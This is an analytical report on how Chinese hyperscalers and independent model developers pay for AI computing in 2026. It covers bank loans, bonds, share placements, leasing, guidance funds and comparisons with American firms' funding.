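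If ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026, the loan would roughly cover the gap between its spending and its profit. Its net profit for the first half was $20 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. A similar second half would bring the year's profit to $40 billion, leaving a gap of $30 billion. The true gap is probably smaller, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. If ByteDance spends only 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), it could cover that from profit and keep the loan for 2027.

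ByteDance's profit is uncertain. In April a Chinese newspaper reported that net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025, which 丁 calculates would leave a little over $9 billion. A Douyin vice-president replied that the decline was much smaller, and that profit had grown excluding changes in the cost of preferred shares and employee options. Bloomberg's profit figure of roughly $50 billion for 2025 and The Information's figure for 2026 both fit the company's account better.

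Borrowing in yuan is cheaper than borrowing in dollars. The median rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, and Tencent and Baidu paid about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds. The five largest American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds.

These low rates partly reflect a weak economy. Chinese banks are finding fewer clients willing to pay more than 3%, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026), and a growing share of their lending goes to state-owned companies, which can press them for low rates. Private companies' share is shrinking. Tencent and ByteDance are private, but they are among the few large borrowers whose business is still growing, which makes them attractive to banks.

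China as a whole has enough savings to fund AI investment. Even in 2027, the AI industry will account for only about 1.5% to 2% of all Chinese investment, according to 虎嗅网. A bank that hesitates to lend is more likely to doubt that a particular company can repay than to lack the money.

Low interest rates help AI companies less than they would help a railway, because chips lose value so fast. A $10 billion cluster with a four-year life loses $2.5 billion of value a year. First-year interest on a loan for the full price would be $280 million at the Chinese rate and $440 million at the American one. The Chinese rate saves the owner $160 million that year, but the owner's main problem is earning back the $2.5 billion.

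Rhodium says the companies borrow from banks instead of selling bonds because banks ask for less public disclosure and like data centres as collateral. Price can't be the main reason, since the yuan bonds cost slightly less than the loans.

The companies sell some bonds. In June 2026 Tencent raised almost $4.7 billion by selling $2.45 billion of dollar bonds and, outside mainland China, 15 billion yuan of yuan bonds. It was Tencent's largest bond sale since 2020, and part of the money was for repaying older debt. In September 2025 Alibaba sold $3.2 billion of notes that pay no interest and can be exchanged for shares. About 80% of that money was for cloud infrastructure.

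At the end of June 2026, Tencent owed 299 billion yuan ($45 billion) in loans and 154 billion yuan ($23 billion) in bonds and notes. TMTPost reports that its borrowing grew by more than 80 billion yuan in the following quarter. Tencent also had 511 billion yuan ($76 billion) in cash, deposits and similar investments in June, and the September figures imply that it still had about as much.

Bank loans have the drawback of falling due sooner than the 10- to 30-year bonds that American cloud companies often sell. Tencent's loans due within a year doubled from 43 billion yuan to 86 billion in the first half of 2026, though some of these may be older loans nearing their due date. A loan of three to five years better matches the life of a chip, but a company that hasn't earned back the money by then must ask its banks for more, whatever the state of the market.

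Chinese state banks have also started to offer "token loans" based on how much computing or AI output a company uses. These are typically worth several million yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Banks Launch Token Loans to Fund AI Firms* (2026). A loan of 5 million yuan ($750,000) would buy about 19 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each, so such loans are useful to small software companies but too small to matter for large clusters.

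### Selling shares

Alibaba raised HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) in August 2026 by selling 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each. It was the company's first share placement since it listed in Hong Kong in 2019. Orders exceeded the shares on offer in less than an hour. Sovereign wealth funds in the Middle East, Europe and Asia bought more than 40% of the shares, according to NextFin News.

Alibaba said it would spend all the proceeds on AI, with about 60% going to expanding its computing capacity around the world and about 40% to very large data centres and to upgrades of storage, databases and networks. The sale raised about 68 billion yuan, almost exactly Alibaba's capital expenditure in the June quarter and slightly less than its combined cash shortfall for the June and September quarters. Alibaba would find it hard to keep making sales of that size every six months, since each one reduces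 existing shareholders' stake in the company.

Money raised by selling new shares never has to be repaid, which suits an investment with uncertain returns. But raising money this way is expensive for Chinese companies. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Moody's report, investors pay less for each dollar of a Chinese cloud company's earnings than for an American one's, so the Chinese company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum.

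Tencent could sell shares in other companies instead of its own. At the end of June 2026, its stakes in listed companies were worth 487 billion yuan ($73 billion), and it valued its stakes in unlisted ones at 388 billion yuan ($58 billion) in its accounts. The listed stakes alone would pay for about two years of capex at the 2026 rate. But selling so much at once would push prices down, and the unlisted stakes are harder to sell. The total value of the listed stakes had also fallen by 39% since September 2025, from 801 billion yuan.

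### Landlords, lessors and property trusts

The hyperscalers also spread the cost by having other companies buy buildings and machines for them. ByteDance, for example, rents nearly all its data-centre space. Its landlords are much smaller companies and have to raise most of the money themselves, often by borrowing against expected rent.

Property trusts let a landlord recover money from a finished data centre. The trust sells units to investors, uses the money to buy the building and pays investors from the rent, while the landlord uses the proceeds to build the next one. In August 2025 two large operators, RangeIDC and GDS, launched mainland China's first publicly traded data-centre trusts, in Shenzhen and Shanghai. A building that lasts 20 years and has a reliable tenant suits these investors, but chips don't, so trusts can pay for at most the building, which is the cheaper part of a cluster.

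Companies can use finance leases to pay for chips. Finance leases were involved in 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from a government research institute cited by 虎嗅网. The computing rental market grew 62% year on year to 68 billion yuan ($10.1 billion) in the first quarter.

Leasing companies can offer good terms because they borrow cheaply. The average interest rate on their bonds fell from 2.37% in 2024 to 1.97% in 2025, according to Lianhe Ratings Global (2026). Companies with the top domestic rating issued 89% of those bonds.

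A company in Sichuan had bought AI chips through sale and leaseback, selling equipment it already owned to a lessor and renting it back to free up cash. When the company went bankrupt, 15 licensed leasing companies suffered direct losses in the second quarter of 2026.

Such borrowing can grow quickly. Suppose a company sells $100 million of chips to lessors for 80% of their value and rents them back. It buys more chips with the $80 million, sells those for $64 million, and continues. It can end up using $500 million of chips while owing $400 million. If new chips improve at the recent rate of 49% a year, the $500 million of chips will be worth about $335 million after twelve months. If the company pays its rent, its debt will fall faster than the chips' value. If it stops paying early on, the lessors will hold chips worth less than the debt, and they may all have to sell them at the same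 time.

Lessors will probably ask for larger deposits or stronger guarantees after fifteen of them lost money on one company, though the losses don't threaten China's financial system. Regulators have also become stricter since 2025 and want leases to finance equipment that the customer actually uses, according to Lianhe Ratings Global. Both changes favour a lessor's safest customers, so Alibaba or Tencent would still get good terms, but a small company renting chips to an AI developer might not.

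### How the American companies pay

American cloud companies have the same problem on a larger scale. The free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Meta's free cash flow fell by 91% to $784 million in the June quarter. Morgan Stanley estimates that capital expenditure now takes nearly all of the big American companies' operating cash flow, up from an average of about 40% over the past decade.

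The five companies have mostly made up the difference with debt. They raised a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, chiefly by selling long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Their borrowing in those six months was more than Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in the whole year.

Much of the American construction boom doesn't appear on these companies' balance sheets. The Bank for International Settlements says it is common for a separate company to own the data centre and borrow the money, as with Meta's Hyperion campus. Most of the construction has been financed in such ways, including with loans that use the chips as collateral, according to an article from the business school Chicago Booth.

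China has nothing comparable to this private lending market or to the American market for long-term corporate bonds. American companies therefore have more sources of funding, though they also need much more money. CICC estimates that American AI investment will need about $3.5 trillion of outside funding by 2030, of which bonds from highly rated companies could supply $1.5 trillion and private funds $1.1 trillion.

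Bond investors were becoming cautious even before the autumn. Their orders for the big cloud companies' bonds fell from almost $5 for every dollar sold in February 2026 to less than $2 by July, according to the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cited by 虎嗅网. In July Amazon had to pay 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points more to sell the longest-dated bonds in a $25 billion issue. The cost of insuring these companies' debt against default also rose, especially for those with lower credit ratings, according to BIS.

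Technology shares then fell in both countries. China's STAR 50 index fell by 43%. That fall had begun before Alibaba's placement in August, and the company still found buyers quickly, but they might pay less now. If its share price fell by 30%, Alibaba would have to issue 43% more shares to raise the same amount. Lower share prices would also reduce what Tencent could get for its stakes in other companies. Model developers are the most exposed because they depend on issuing new shares.

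A fall in share prices affects the large American companies less directly, because they were raising money mainly from bondholders, but it still makes lenders ask whether AI will earn enough to repay them. ByteDance has no listed shares, but its banks could ask the same question when its loan falls due in three to five years.

The latest company accounts end in September, so they cover little of the autumn and contain little evidence of the damage. In November, executives did not suggest that money was the immediate problem. Wu warned that Alibaba might cut its long-term investment plan, but he blamed changing rules on computing around the world. Tencent expected capex to stay near its peak through 2027.

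### How much more they could borrow

Lenders often compare a company's net debt, which is debt minus cash, with its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). The ratio shows roughly how many years of earnings it would take to repay the net debt. At the end of 2025 it was about 0.3 for the five large American companies, according to CICC. Tencent's ratio was about 0.04 in September 2026, after the company had gone into net debt. Its EBITDA for that quarter was almost 22 times its interest and related costs.

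CICC estimated that the American companies could sell $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion of bonds by 2030, or two to four times their current yearly operating cash flow. It based the estimate on rating agencies' debt limits, how much of one industry's debt bond indexes can absorb, and a target ratio of debt to EBITDA. Part of the estimated bond sales depends on future growth. The table limits the Chinese companies' net debt more cautiously, to one and two times current earnings.

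| | Yearly earnings | Net debt | Further borrowing up to 1× earnings | Further borrowing up to 2× earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | $50bn (EBITDA) | $2bn | $48bn | $97bn |
| Alibaba | $19bn (before interest, tax and amortisation) | assumed zero | $19bn | $39bn |
| ByteDance | $40bn (net profit) | assumed $30bn | $10bn | $50bn |
| Total | $109bn | $32bn | $77bn | $186bn |

Tencent's earnings are annualized from the first nine months of 2026, Alibaba's are the September quarter multiplied by four, and ByteDance's are its reported first-half profit doubled. The Alibaba and ByteDance figures are lower than their EBITDA would be, so the table probably understates what they could borrow. But Alibaba's September quarter was a good one, which raises its estimate. The table also assumes ByteDance spends its whole new loan and has no net savings, though it may well have some.

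Credit-rating agencies' judgements broadly support the estimate. According to Caixin Global, Moody's describes the Chinese companies' borrowing as disciplined and their large cash balances as an important strength, but thinks they have less financial flexibility than American companies. It expects their free cash flow to fall sharply in 2026 and 2027, possibly below zero at several of them, and thinks they may sell more bonds abroad. The report came out in September, before Tencent disclosed that it had moved into net debt.

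EBITDA also overstates how much a company that owns many AI chips can repay, because it leaves out depreciation. The chips last four or five years, and money spent replacing them can't go to lenders. If Tencent depreciates its 2026 capex of roughly 248 billion yuan over five years, its quarterly depreciation will rise by about 12 billion yuan ($1.9 billion). That increase would double the September quarter's depreciation charge on property and equipment, and it equals a fifth of that quarter's operating profit. The ratio also leaves out future rent. A cautious bank would therefore stay closer to the lower limit.

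The companies can borrow the $77 billion to $186 billion only once, but their older businesses still pay for most of what they buy. If its shortfall continued at the September quarter's rate, Alibaba would reach the lower limit in about a year and the upper one in the summer of 2028, around the time Wu expects cash flow to turn positive. Tencent would take more than two years to reach its upper limit even if it kept making prepayments on the same scale.

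ByteDance would get there sooner if it carried out its most ambitious plan. If it spent $100 billion in 2027 and made a profit of $40 billion, the gap would be about $60 billion, more than the table's upper limit for new borrowing. Depreciation and any savings would narrow the gap, but ByteDance would need much higher profits or new shareholders to spend that much for several years.

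## How the independent model developers raise money

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have no large established business to pay for their chips, so they sell shares. Private investors put 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into the four companies in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), according to a summary of the full Rhodium report by Huxiu (虎嗅网).

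### Why they can't borrow like Tencent

The independent model developers have little cash coming in and few assets to pledge, whereas a bank that lends to Tencent can expect repayment from games and advertising profits and can take a data centre as security. Much of the developers' value lies in a few hundred researchers, who can resign. A developer that rents its computing has no machines to pledge, and one that wants to buy a cluster on credit needs a lender that will accept chips as security even though they lose value quickly.

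In September 2026 Zhipu sold 20.14 billion yuan ($3.0 billion) of convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares at a fixed price, according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). The bonds pay no interest, and the exchange price is about HK$893, 25% above the price of the new shares Zhipu sold at the same time. If the shares trade above HK$893 when the bonds mature in 2027, the holders will probably take shares and Zhipu will keep the money. If they trade below it, Zhipu will owe $3 billion in cash, roughly three times its current annual revenue. The lenders are therefore relying on Zhipu's share price or its ability to raise new money.

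### Private rounds, listings and later share sales

Private rounds supplied more than half of the 179 billion yuan. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion in June. Moonshot had raised about $3.9 billion in the six months to May, according to Yang (2026), in *消息称 Kimi 估值涨至 315 亿美元*, though some of that may date from December 2025. In July it raised another $3.5 billion after seeking only $1 billion to $2 billion, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars; the valuation was $35 billion.)

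Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January, and MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day. A listed company can raise more money quickly by selling new shares to a few chosen investors. Zhipu did so in July and raised HK$31.4 billion ($4.0 billion), according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026).

| Money raised, January to August 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's June round | 50 |
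| Moonshot's private rounds | about 50 |
| Zhipu's July placement | 27 |
| Both January listings, any later share sales by MiniMax, and other money (remainder) | about 52 |
| Total | 179 |

The two largest deals of the autumn came too late for that count. In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion, $3 billion of it from convertible bonds and the rest from new shares. DeepSeek's second round, which appeared in company records in November, raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion). Including these deals, the four developers have raised at least 318 billion yuan ($47 billion) in 2026, almost half of it by DeepSeek.

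### From High-Flyer's profits to outside investors

Until 2026 DeepSeek got most of its money from the profits of High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, which uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. DeepSeek therefore did not have to show investors any revenue and could work more like a research institute than a business. But its budget also depended on the Chinese stock market, where High-Flyer made its money.

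*Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), from the data company PitchBook, lists a $700 million DeepSeek deal in August 2025. Most other reports describe the June 2026 round as DeepSeek's first outside funding, so the entry is probably a mistake or refers to money from inside the group.

DeepSeek wanted share options for its staff and money for further technical work, one investor told Caixin. Market participants said its funding round was closed to foreigners, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a fuller version of Caixin's story. Founder Liang Wenfeng put in 20 billion yuan of his own, leaving about 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) for outside investors. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

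*Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reported that the round valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion. The company registry supports this. According to Eastmoney, the national AI fund received about 0.28% of the company for 1 billion yuan, which implies a value of roughly 357 billion yuan ($53 billion).

The second round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) and drew far more investors than the first, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Tencent and CATL's funds each provided about 9.6% of the money, or 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). China Mobile and an arm of the broker Citic Securities each provided about 7.7%, and the investment firm Monolith 7.2%. The rest came from several venture capital firms and from companies including the carmaker Geely, the phone maker Vivo and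 the food-delivery company Meituan.

DeepSeek probably needed such a wide group of investors because Chinese venture capital is too small for a round this large. New Chinese venture funds registered 154 billion yuan ($23 billion) in the first five months of 2026 (Yap, 2026, *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*), and DeepSeek's second round equals two thirds of that. Industrial companies and state telecom operators have larger balance sheets than venture funds, and they may also want access to DeepSeek's models or want DeepSeek as a customer.

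Liang has kept control of DeepSeek. After the first round he held 81.6% of its main company, according to WireScreen (2026), which studied who owns the leading Chinese developers. If he bought nothing in the second round, his stake is now about 67%. He could sell much more before losing his majority, so fear of losing control is unlikely to limit DeepSeek's fundraising soon.

### Valuations, margins and losses

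Investors value the Chinese developers at higher multiples of revenue than the American ones. Rhodium divided each company's valuation by its annual recurring revenue and got about 46 for Zhipu, 50 for Moonshot and 163 for DeepSeek, against 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. DeepSeek's recurring revenue was only about $500 million, so its November valuation raises the ratio to around 180 unless revenue has grown since.

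Moonshot's valuation rose between mid-June and September, but fell from about 105 times its recurring revenue to about 50 times. In mid-June, its recurring revenue passed $300 million while investors were discussing a valuation of $31.5 billion. The company released its Kimi K3 model in July, and its recurring revenue was about $1 billion, according to Rhodium's September report. By then, it was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

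DeepSeek's ratio is harder to justify by sales growth. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* attributes DeepSeek's valuation to its status as a national champion and to an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. The report correctly describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, but the known state stakes are small. China Mobile's share of the second round is about 1.3% of the company.

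Zhipu had sales of 724 million yuan ($108 million) in 2025 and MiniMax had $79 million, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). Both companies more than doubled their sales that year but still lost money.

Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%. OpenAI's was reportedly 39% in the first quarter and Anthropic's about 65%. DeepSeek reportedly keeps 83% of what it charges for access to its models through other companies' software, but that figure covers only one product and excludes research costs.

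At these margins, recurring revenue of about $1 billion leaves Zhipu roughly $260 million a year, and $800 million leaves MiniMax about $140 million. The companies must pay for research, salaries and training out of these amounts, which together would only just cover a four-month run on a $5 billion cluster.

The developers increasingly look abroad for customers who will pay more. Foreign sales made up 61% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 and have made up more than half of Moonshot's since late 2025. Moonshot is also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from offering its K3 model on their clouds. K3 is free to download, but most companies don't have the hardware to run it. The talks are at an early stage, and American restrictions could end this source of income.

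### How far behind America they are

The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Lee, *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That is 3.6 times the $47 billion that the four Chinese companies are known to have raised in eleven months.

In the most widely quoted comparison, Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Tng and George give a similar figure of $10.5 billion for Chinese venture investment in AI that year. But Yap, who runs the Asian business of the finance company EquitiesFirst, cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that Chinese start-ups received about a tenth as much as American ones between 2023 and 2026. That estimate puts the American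 total at over $380 billion, although Stanford's 2025 figure and what the three developers raised in the first quarter of 2026 already add up to $458 billion. Boston Consulting Group probably counted fewer kinds of deal or stopped counting earlier.

The year Stanford covers also ended just before the Chinese boom. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($45 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (Hu, 2026). The total is from a Chinese data provider that may define AI more broadly than Stanford does. For the first quarter, for example, Lee gives a Chinese total of more than 110 billion yuan ($16 billion), while PitchBook had recorded only $9.1 billion by 12 April.

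A larger problem is that figures for private investment in start-ups leave out most of the money China spends on AI. Servers that Alibaba buys with its own profits don't count, for example, because no investor has put money into a start-up. Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure in 2025, more than Stanford's figure for the whole country. High-Flyer's payments to DeepSeek probably don't count either.

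Stanford's figures also omit American hyperscalers' purchases, but omitting both countries' hyperscalers makes China look weaker because its spending depends more on established companies. Capital Group, an investment firm cited by Lee, estimates that large American technology companies made $425 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, 7.5 times the $57 billion made by Chinese ones. Adding these amounts to Stanford's gives an American-to-Chinese ratio of about 10 to 1, though this counts some money twice because developers use investors' money to rent the hyperscalers' machines.

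Stanford's ratio also omits most state money, since little of it would appear in a count of private deals. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists government spending, loans from state-dominated banks and state-backed venture funds alongside corporate investment as sources of Chinese AI funding. Most of the state money doesn't reach the model developers, however, so the ratio is a better guide to the funding gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI than to the one between China and the United States.

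### What falling share prices have changed

In its July placement, Zhipu sold 19.8 million shares at HK$1,588 each. The STAR 50 began its 43% fall about two weeks later. In September, Zhipu sold 22.0 million shares at HK$714 each and raised half as much money as in July.

Investors' reactions also changed. Zhipu's shares soared when it announced the July placement (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). In September they fell by as much as 10.5% in a day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (Z.AI is Zhipu's international name).

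The wider market only partly explains the fall in Zhipu's share price. Zhipu trades in Hong Kong, while the STAR 50 covers shares listed in Shanghai, and Moonshot's release of K3 in July gave Zhipu a stronger competitor. Whatever the cause, a lower share price means Zhipu must issue more shares to raise the same amount. At the September price, raising another $5 billion entirely through new shares would require issuing about 55 million, or 11% of the company.

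The target for DeepSeek's second round, by contrast, rose from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion because of high demand, and the company's value rose by more than 70% between the two rounds. Investors may have agreed on the price before the worst of the fall, since the round was already well advanced in September, but they still went through with the investment.

Moonshot signalled in July that it might list within six months, according to *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026). It opened the last private round before its planned listing in August, but had not listed by early November. Investors in such a round pay according to what they expect the shares to fetch on the market, and Zhipu, the obvious comparison, was worth about $44 billion at its September placement price. If Zhipu's shares keep falling, Moonshot will find it difficult to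 defend a valuation of $50 billion.

DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai would take place in a market that has fallen, and it would compete for investors' money with chipmakers that also want to raise large sums. In May, Caixin was already reporting doubts that mainland investors could absorb an offering as large as the memory-chip maker CXMT's. Private rounds have so far held up better than public share sales, but private investors eventually need a market in which to sell their shares.

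### The runs they could pay for alone

The table estimates the largest four-month run each developer could pay for with the money it is known to have raised in 2026. The third column assumes the company spends all of it on chips and servers that last four years. The fourth assumes it spends a quarter of the money renting a cluster, at twice the owner's cost. Both columns give the run's cost to the cluster's owner, so they are comparable.

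| | Raised in 2026 | Run on its own cluster | Run on a rented cluster | Price of the rented cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $23bn | $1.9bn | $2.9bn | $35bn |
| Zhipu | $9bn, excluding its listing | $0.8bn | $1.1bn | $14bn |
| Moonshot | $7bn | $0.6bn | $0.9bn | $11bn |
| MiniMax | at most $8bn | at most $0.7bn | at most $1.0bn | at most $12bn |

MiniMax's upper limit is the whole remainder from the earlier table. That remainder includes money Zhipu raised in its listing, so the true figure for MiniMax is lower. Zhipu's total includes the $3 billion of bonds that it may have to repay in 2027.

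No developer would spend all its money on one cluster, because it also has to pay staff, serve customers and run experiments. If DeepSeek spent half of its money on a training cluster, it could afford a training run costing about $1 billion. On the same basis, the other three could afford runs costing perhaps $300 million to $400 million. DeepSeek can now afford the cluster of 50,000 Nvidia GB300s that Liang said in May was out of reach, which would cost $4 billion to $8 billion at American prices. With Huawei's chips, any of these sums would buy only half to two thirds as much computing.

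The rented runs are possible only if somebody owns a large enough cluster. Even Huawei's Horinger site could support a run of at most about $530 million. Building the $11 billion cluster in Moonshot's row would take almost five months of Alibaba's capital expenditure at its 2026 rate, and Alibaba would then have to keep its own researchers and other customers off the cluster for four months. Larger clusters exist abroad, but the remote-access rule now restricts their use.

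A landlord would also want security for the years after the training run. A guarantee like Meta's would be worth much less from Moonshot, so Moonshot would probably have to pay in advance or sign a multi-year contract, which would use up the cash that renting was supposed to save.

Shareholdings may make a deal easier. Tencent has invested in all five of the developers that WireScreen studied and Alibaba in three of them, including 12.6% of MiniMax. A hyperscaler that owns part of a developer gains if the developer's model succeeds, so it may accept a lower rent or a shorter contract. But some of its investment may then come back to it as rent, which would be the circular financing that Xiong, the UBS analyst, did not see in China in 2025. If the developer failed, the hyperscaler would also lose both its investment and a customer.

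## What central and local government contribute

State-owned investors supplied about 28.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) in DeepSeek's second funding round, or 27% of the total, compared with 2% in its first, according to ifeng's summary of a report in The Information. China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, Citic Securities and the insurer China Life each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund put in 1 billion ($150 million), as it had in June. Of these investors, only the AI fund exists mainly to carry out industrial policy. The others are businesses, though the government can influence what they invest in.

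### How a guidance fund works

The AI fund is one of about two thousand government guidance funds, which use public money to draw private money into favoured industries. The public money comes from taxes, land sales and state-owned partners, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Local governments turned to these funds after a 2014 change to the budget law, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. The change let higher authorities take back money that a local government had left unspent for more than two years, and a fund was a convenient place to put unspent money.

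A guidance fund normally buys shares in companies rather than giving them grants, so the state can later sell the shares to pay for new investments. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that the model has many advantages over older kinds of industrial policy but calls it "no silver bullet". In December 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning commission, issued rules on where the funds may and may not invest.

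National fund managers rarely choose companies themselves. Wang describes a chain in which a national fund invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds typically run by private venture capital firms. Local officials often add a requirement that a company invest some of the money in their area. They change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that produce results quickly. Investors also add redemption clauses, which require a company to buy back their shares with interest if it misses a target, such as going public by a certain date. More than 80% of Chinese venture capital and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and in about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

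A redemption clause makes an investment work much like a loan. If a developer spends the money on chips and misses its target four years later, it owes the full sum plus interest after the chips have lost most of their value. Local investment conditions also complicate building a large cluster, because a developer with money from three provinces may have to spend some of it in each.

Some Chinese commentators consider the funds a national advantage. One, quoted in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, argues that AI needs more money, for longer, than markets alone will provide, and that policy banks and guidance funds can supply this "patient capital". Wang finds, however, that although the funds nominally have 15 to 20 years, investors often want a return within three to five by the time the money reaches a company. Rules issued in 2025 encourage longer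 investments and more tolerance of losses, according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a Rhodium Group report for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

### Why announced sizes mislead

The announced size of a guidance fund is usually a target. Suppose a city announces a 10 billion yuan fund, promises 3 billion itself and finds partners who promise another 3 billion. The fund then has 6 billion in commitments. Its investors pay only as the managers find companies to invest in, so after a few years the fund may have received 2 billion.

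The national figures have a similar gap. According to Wang, 2,023 guidance funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan ($960 billion) at the end of 2024, against targets of 10.39 trillion ($1.55 trillion). A larger total of 7.7 trillion yuan also includes funds for public-private infrastructure projects. Stanford SCCEI reports that government funds channelled $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. This figure probably counts commitments too, since it is so close to the 6.44 trillion yuan.

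Figures for cash actually paid in are harder to find. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (战投观察, 2026), a commentator's count of state investments in AI, reports that investors have paid 30.1 billion yuan into the China Internet Investment Fund, out of a planned 100 billion ($15 billion). The internet regulator and the finance ministry set up the fund in 2017.

Adding up the funds' sizes also counts some money more than once, because many funds invest in other funds. The national AI fund, for example, received 60 billion of its 60.06 billion yuan from the third phase of the national chip fund.

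### The national funds

| Fund | Started | Announced size | What it has invested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, phase I | 2014 | 138.7bn yuan ($21bn) | Chip and memory manufacturers and their suppliers |
| National chip fund, phase II | 2019 | 204bn yuan ($30bn) | The chip industry |
| National chip fund, phase III | 2024 | 344bn yuan ($51bn) | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and 60bn yuan for the AI fund |
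| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60.06bn yuan ($9bn) | Model developers, robot makers and other AI companies |
| National venture capital guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100bn yuan ($15bn) | Chips, quantum technology, medicine and AI, through regional funds |

The chip fund's three phases total 687 billion yuan ($102 billion). The finance ministry and the China Development Bank, a state policy bank, supplied most of the money for the first phase, which backed the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several equipment suppliers. Subtracting the AI fund's 60 billion yuan leaves at most 284 billion yuan ($42 billion) in the third phase for chips.

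The AI fund has invested slowly. In October 2026 Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, said it had backed a number of high-quality projects. 战投观察 searched company registers and press reports and found about 16 deals. It could trace about 5.4 billion yuan ($810 million) of investment in them, or 9% of the fund, after 21 months. The true amount may be higher, because the fund helped to lead a funding round at Moonshot and 战投观察 gives no figure for the fund's share.

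The national AI fund has disclosed direct investments in three companies that build large models: DeepSeek, Moonshot and the video-model business Kling, according to 财新's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). It paid 1.4 billion yuan ($210 million) for about 1.1% of Kling. These choices are unusual because the fund was meant for early-stage investment, as Cao (2025) reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were already worth tens of billions of dollars. Boullenois and colleagues say guidance funds have often preferred large or established companies because their managers face frequent reviews and auditors who tolerate few losses.

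The venture capital guidance fund has three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong. Each has a registered size of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan. Together they total at least 107 billion yuan, more than the national fund, and the extra money presumably comes from regional partners. The government hopes the national fund will eventually attract 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) of regional and private money, ten times its size.

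That goal looks ambitious. State investors supplied 81% of the money in Chinese private-equity and venture funds in 2025, up from 65% in 2019, according to Boullenois and colleagues. At that ratio, 1 trillion yuan would include only 190 billion ($28 billion) of private money. Boullenois and colleagues think public money is part of why private investors have left. But those investors were also leaving for other reasons, including American limits on investment in Chinese technology and Beijing's 2021 campaign against Chinese internet companies.

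### Chips before models

Since 2023, guidance funds and state investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, according to 虎嗅网's summary of the full Rhodium report. Banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. In AI cloud computing, the government's direct share was about 30%, while private investors provided most of the money for models and applications.

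The 47% figure covers purchases of shares, often in chipmakers, and excludes the servers that Alibaba and Tencent buy with their profits and loans. It therefore does not mean that the state pays for half of China's AI hardware.

MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also finds in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that the government gives its heaviest support to semiconductors. CICC attributes the focus on chips to the shortage caused by American export controls, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). Another reason, according to 虎嗅网, is that chips and servers can serve as collateral, which model developers mostly lack.

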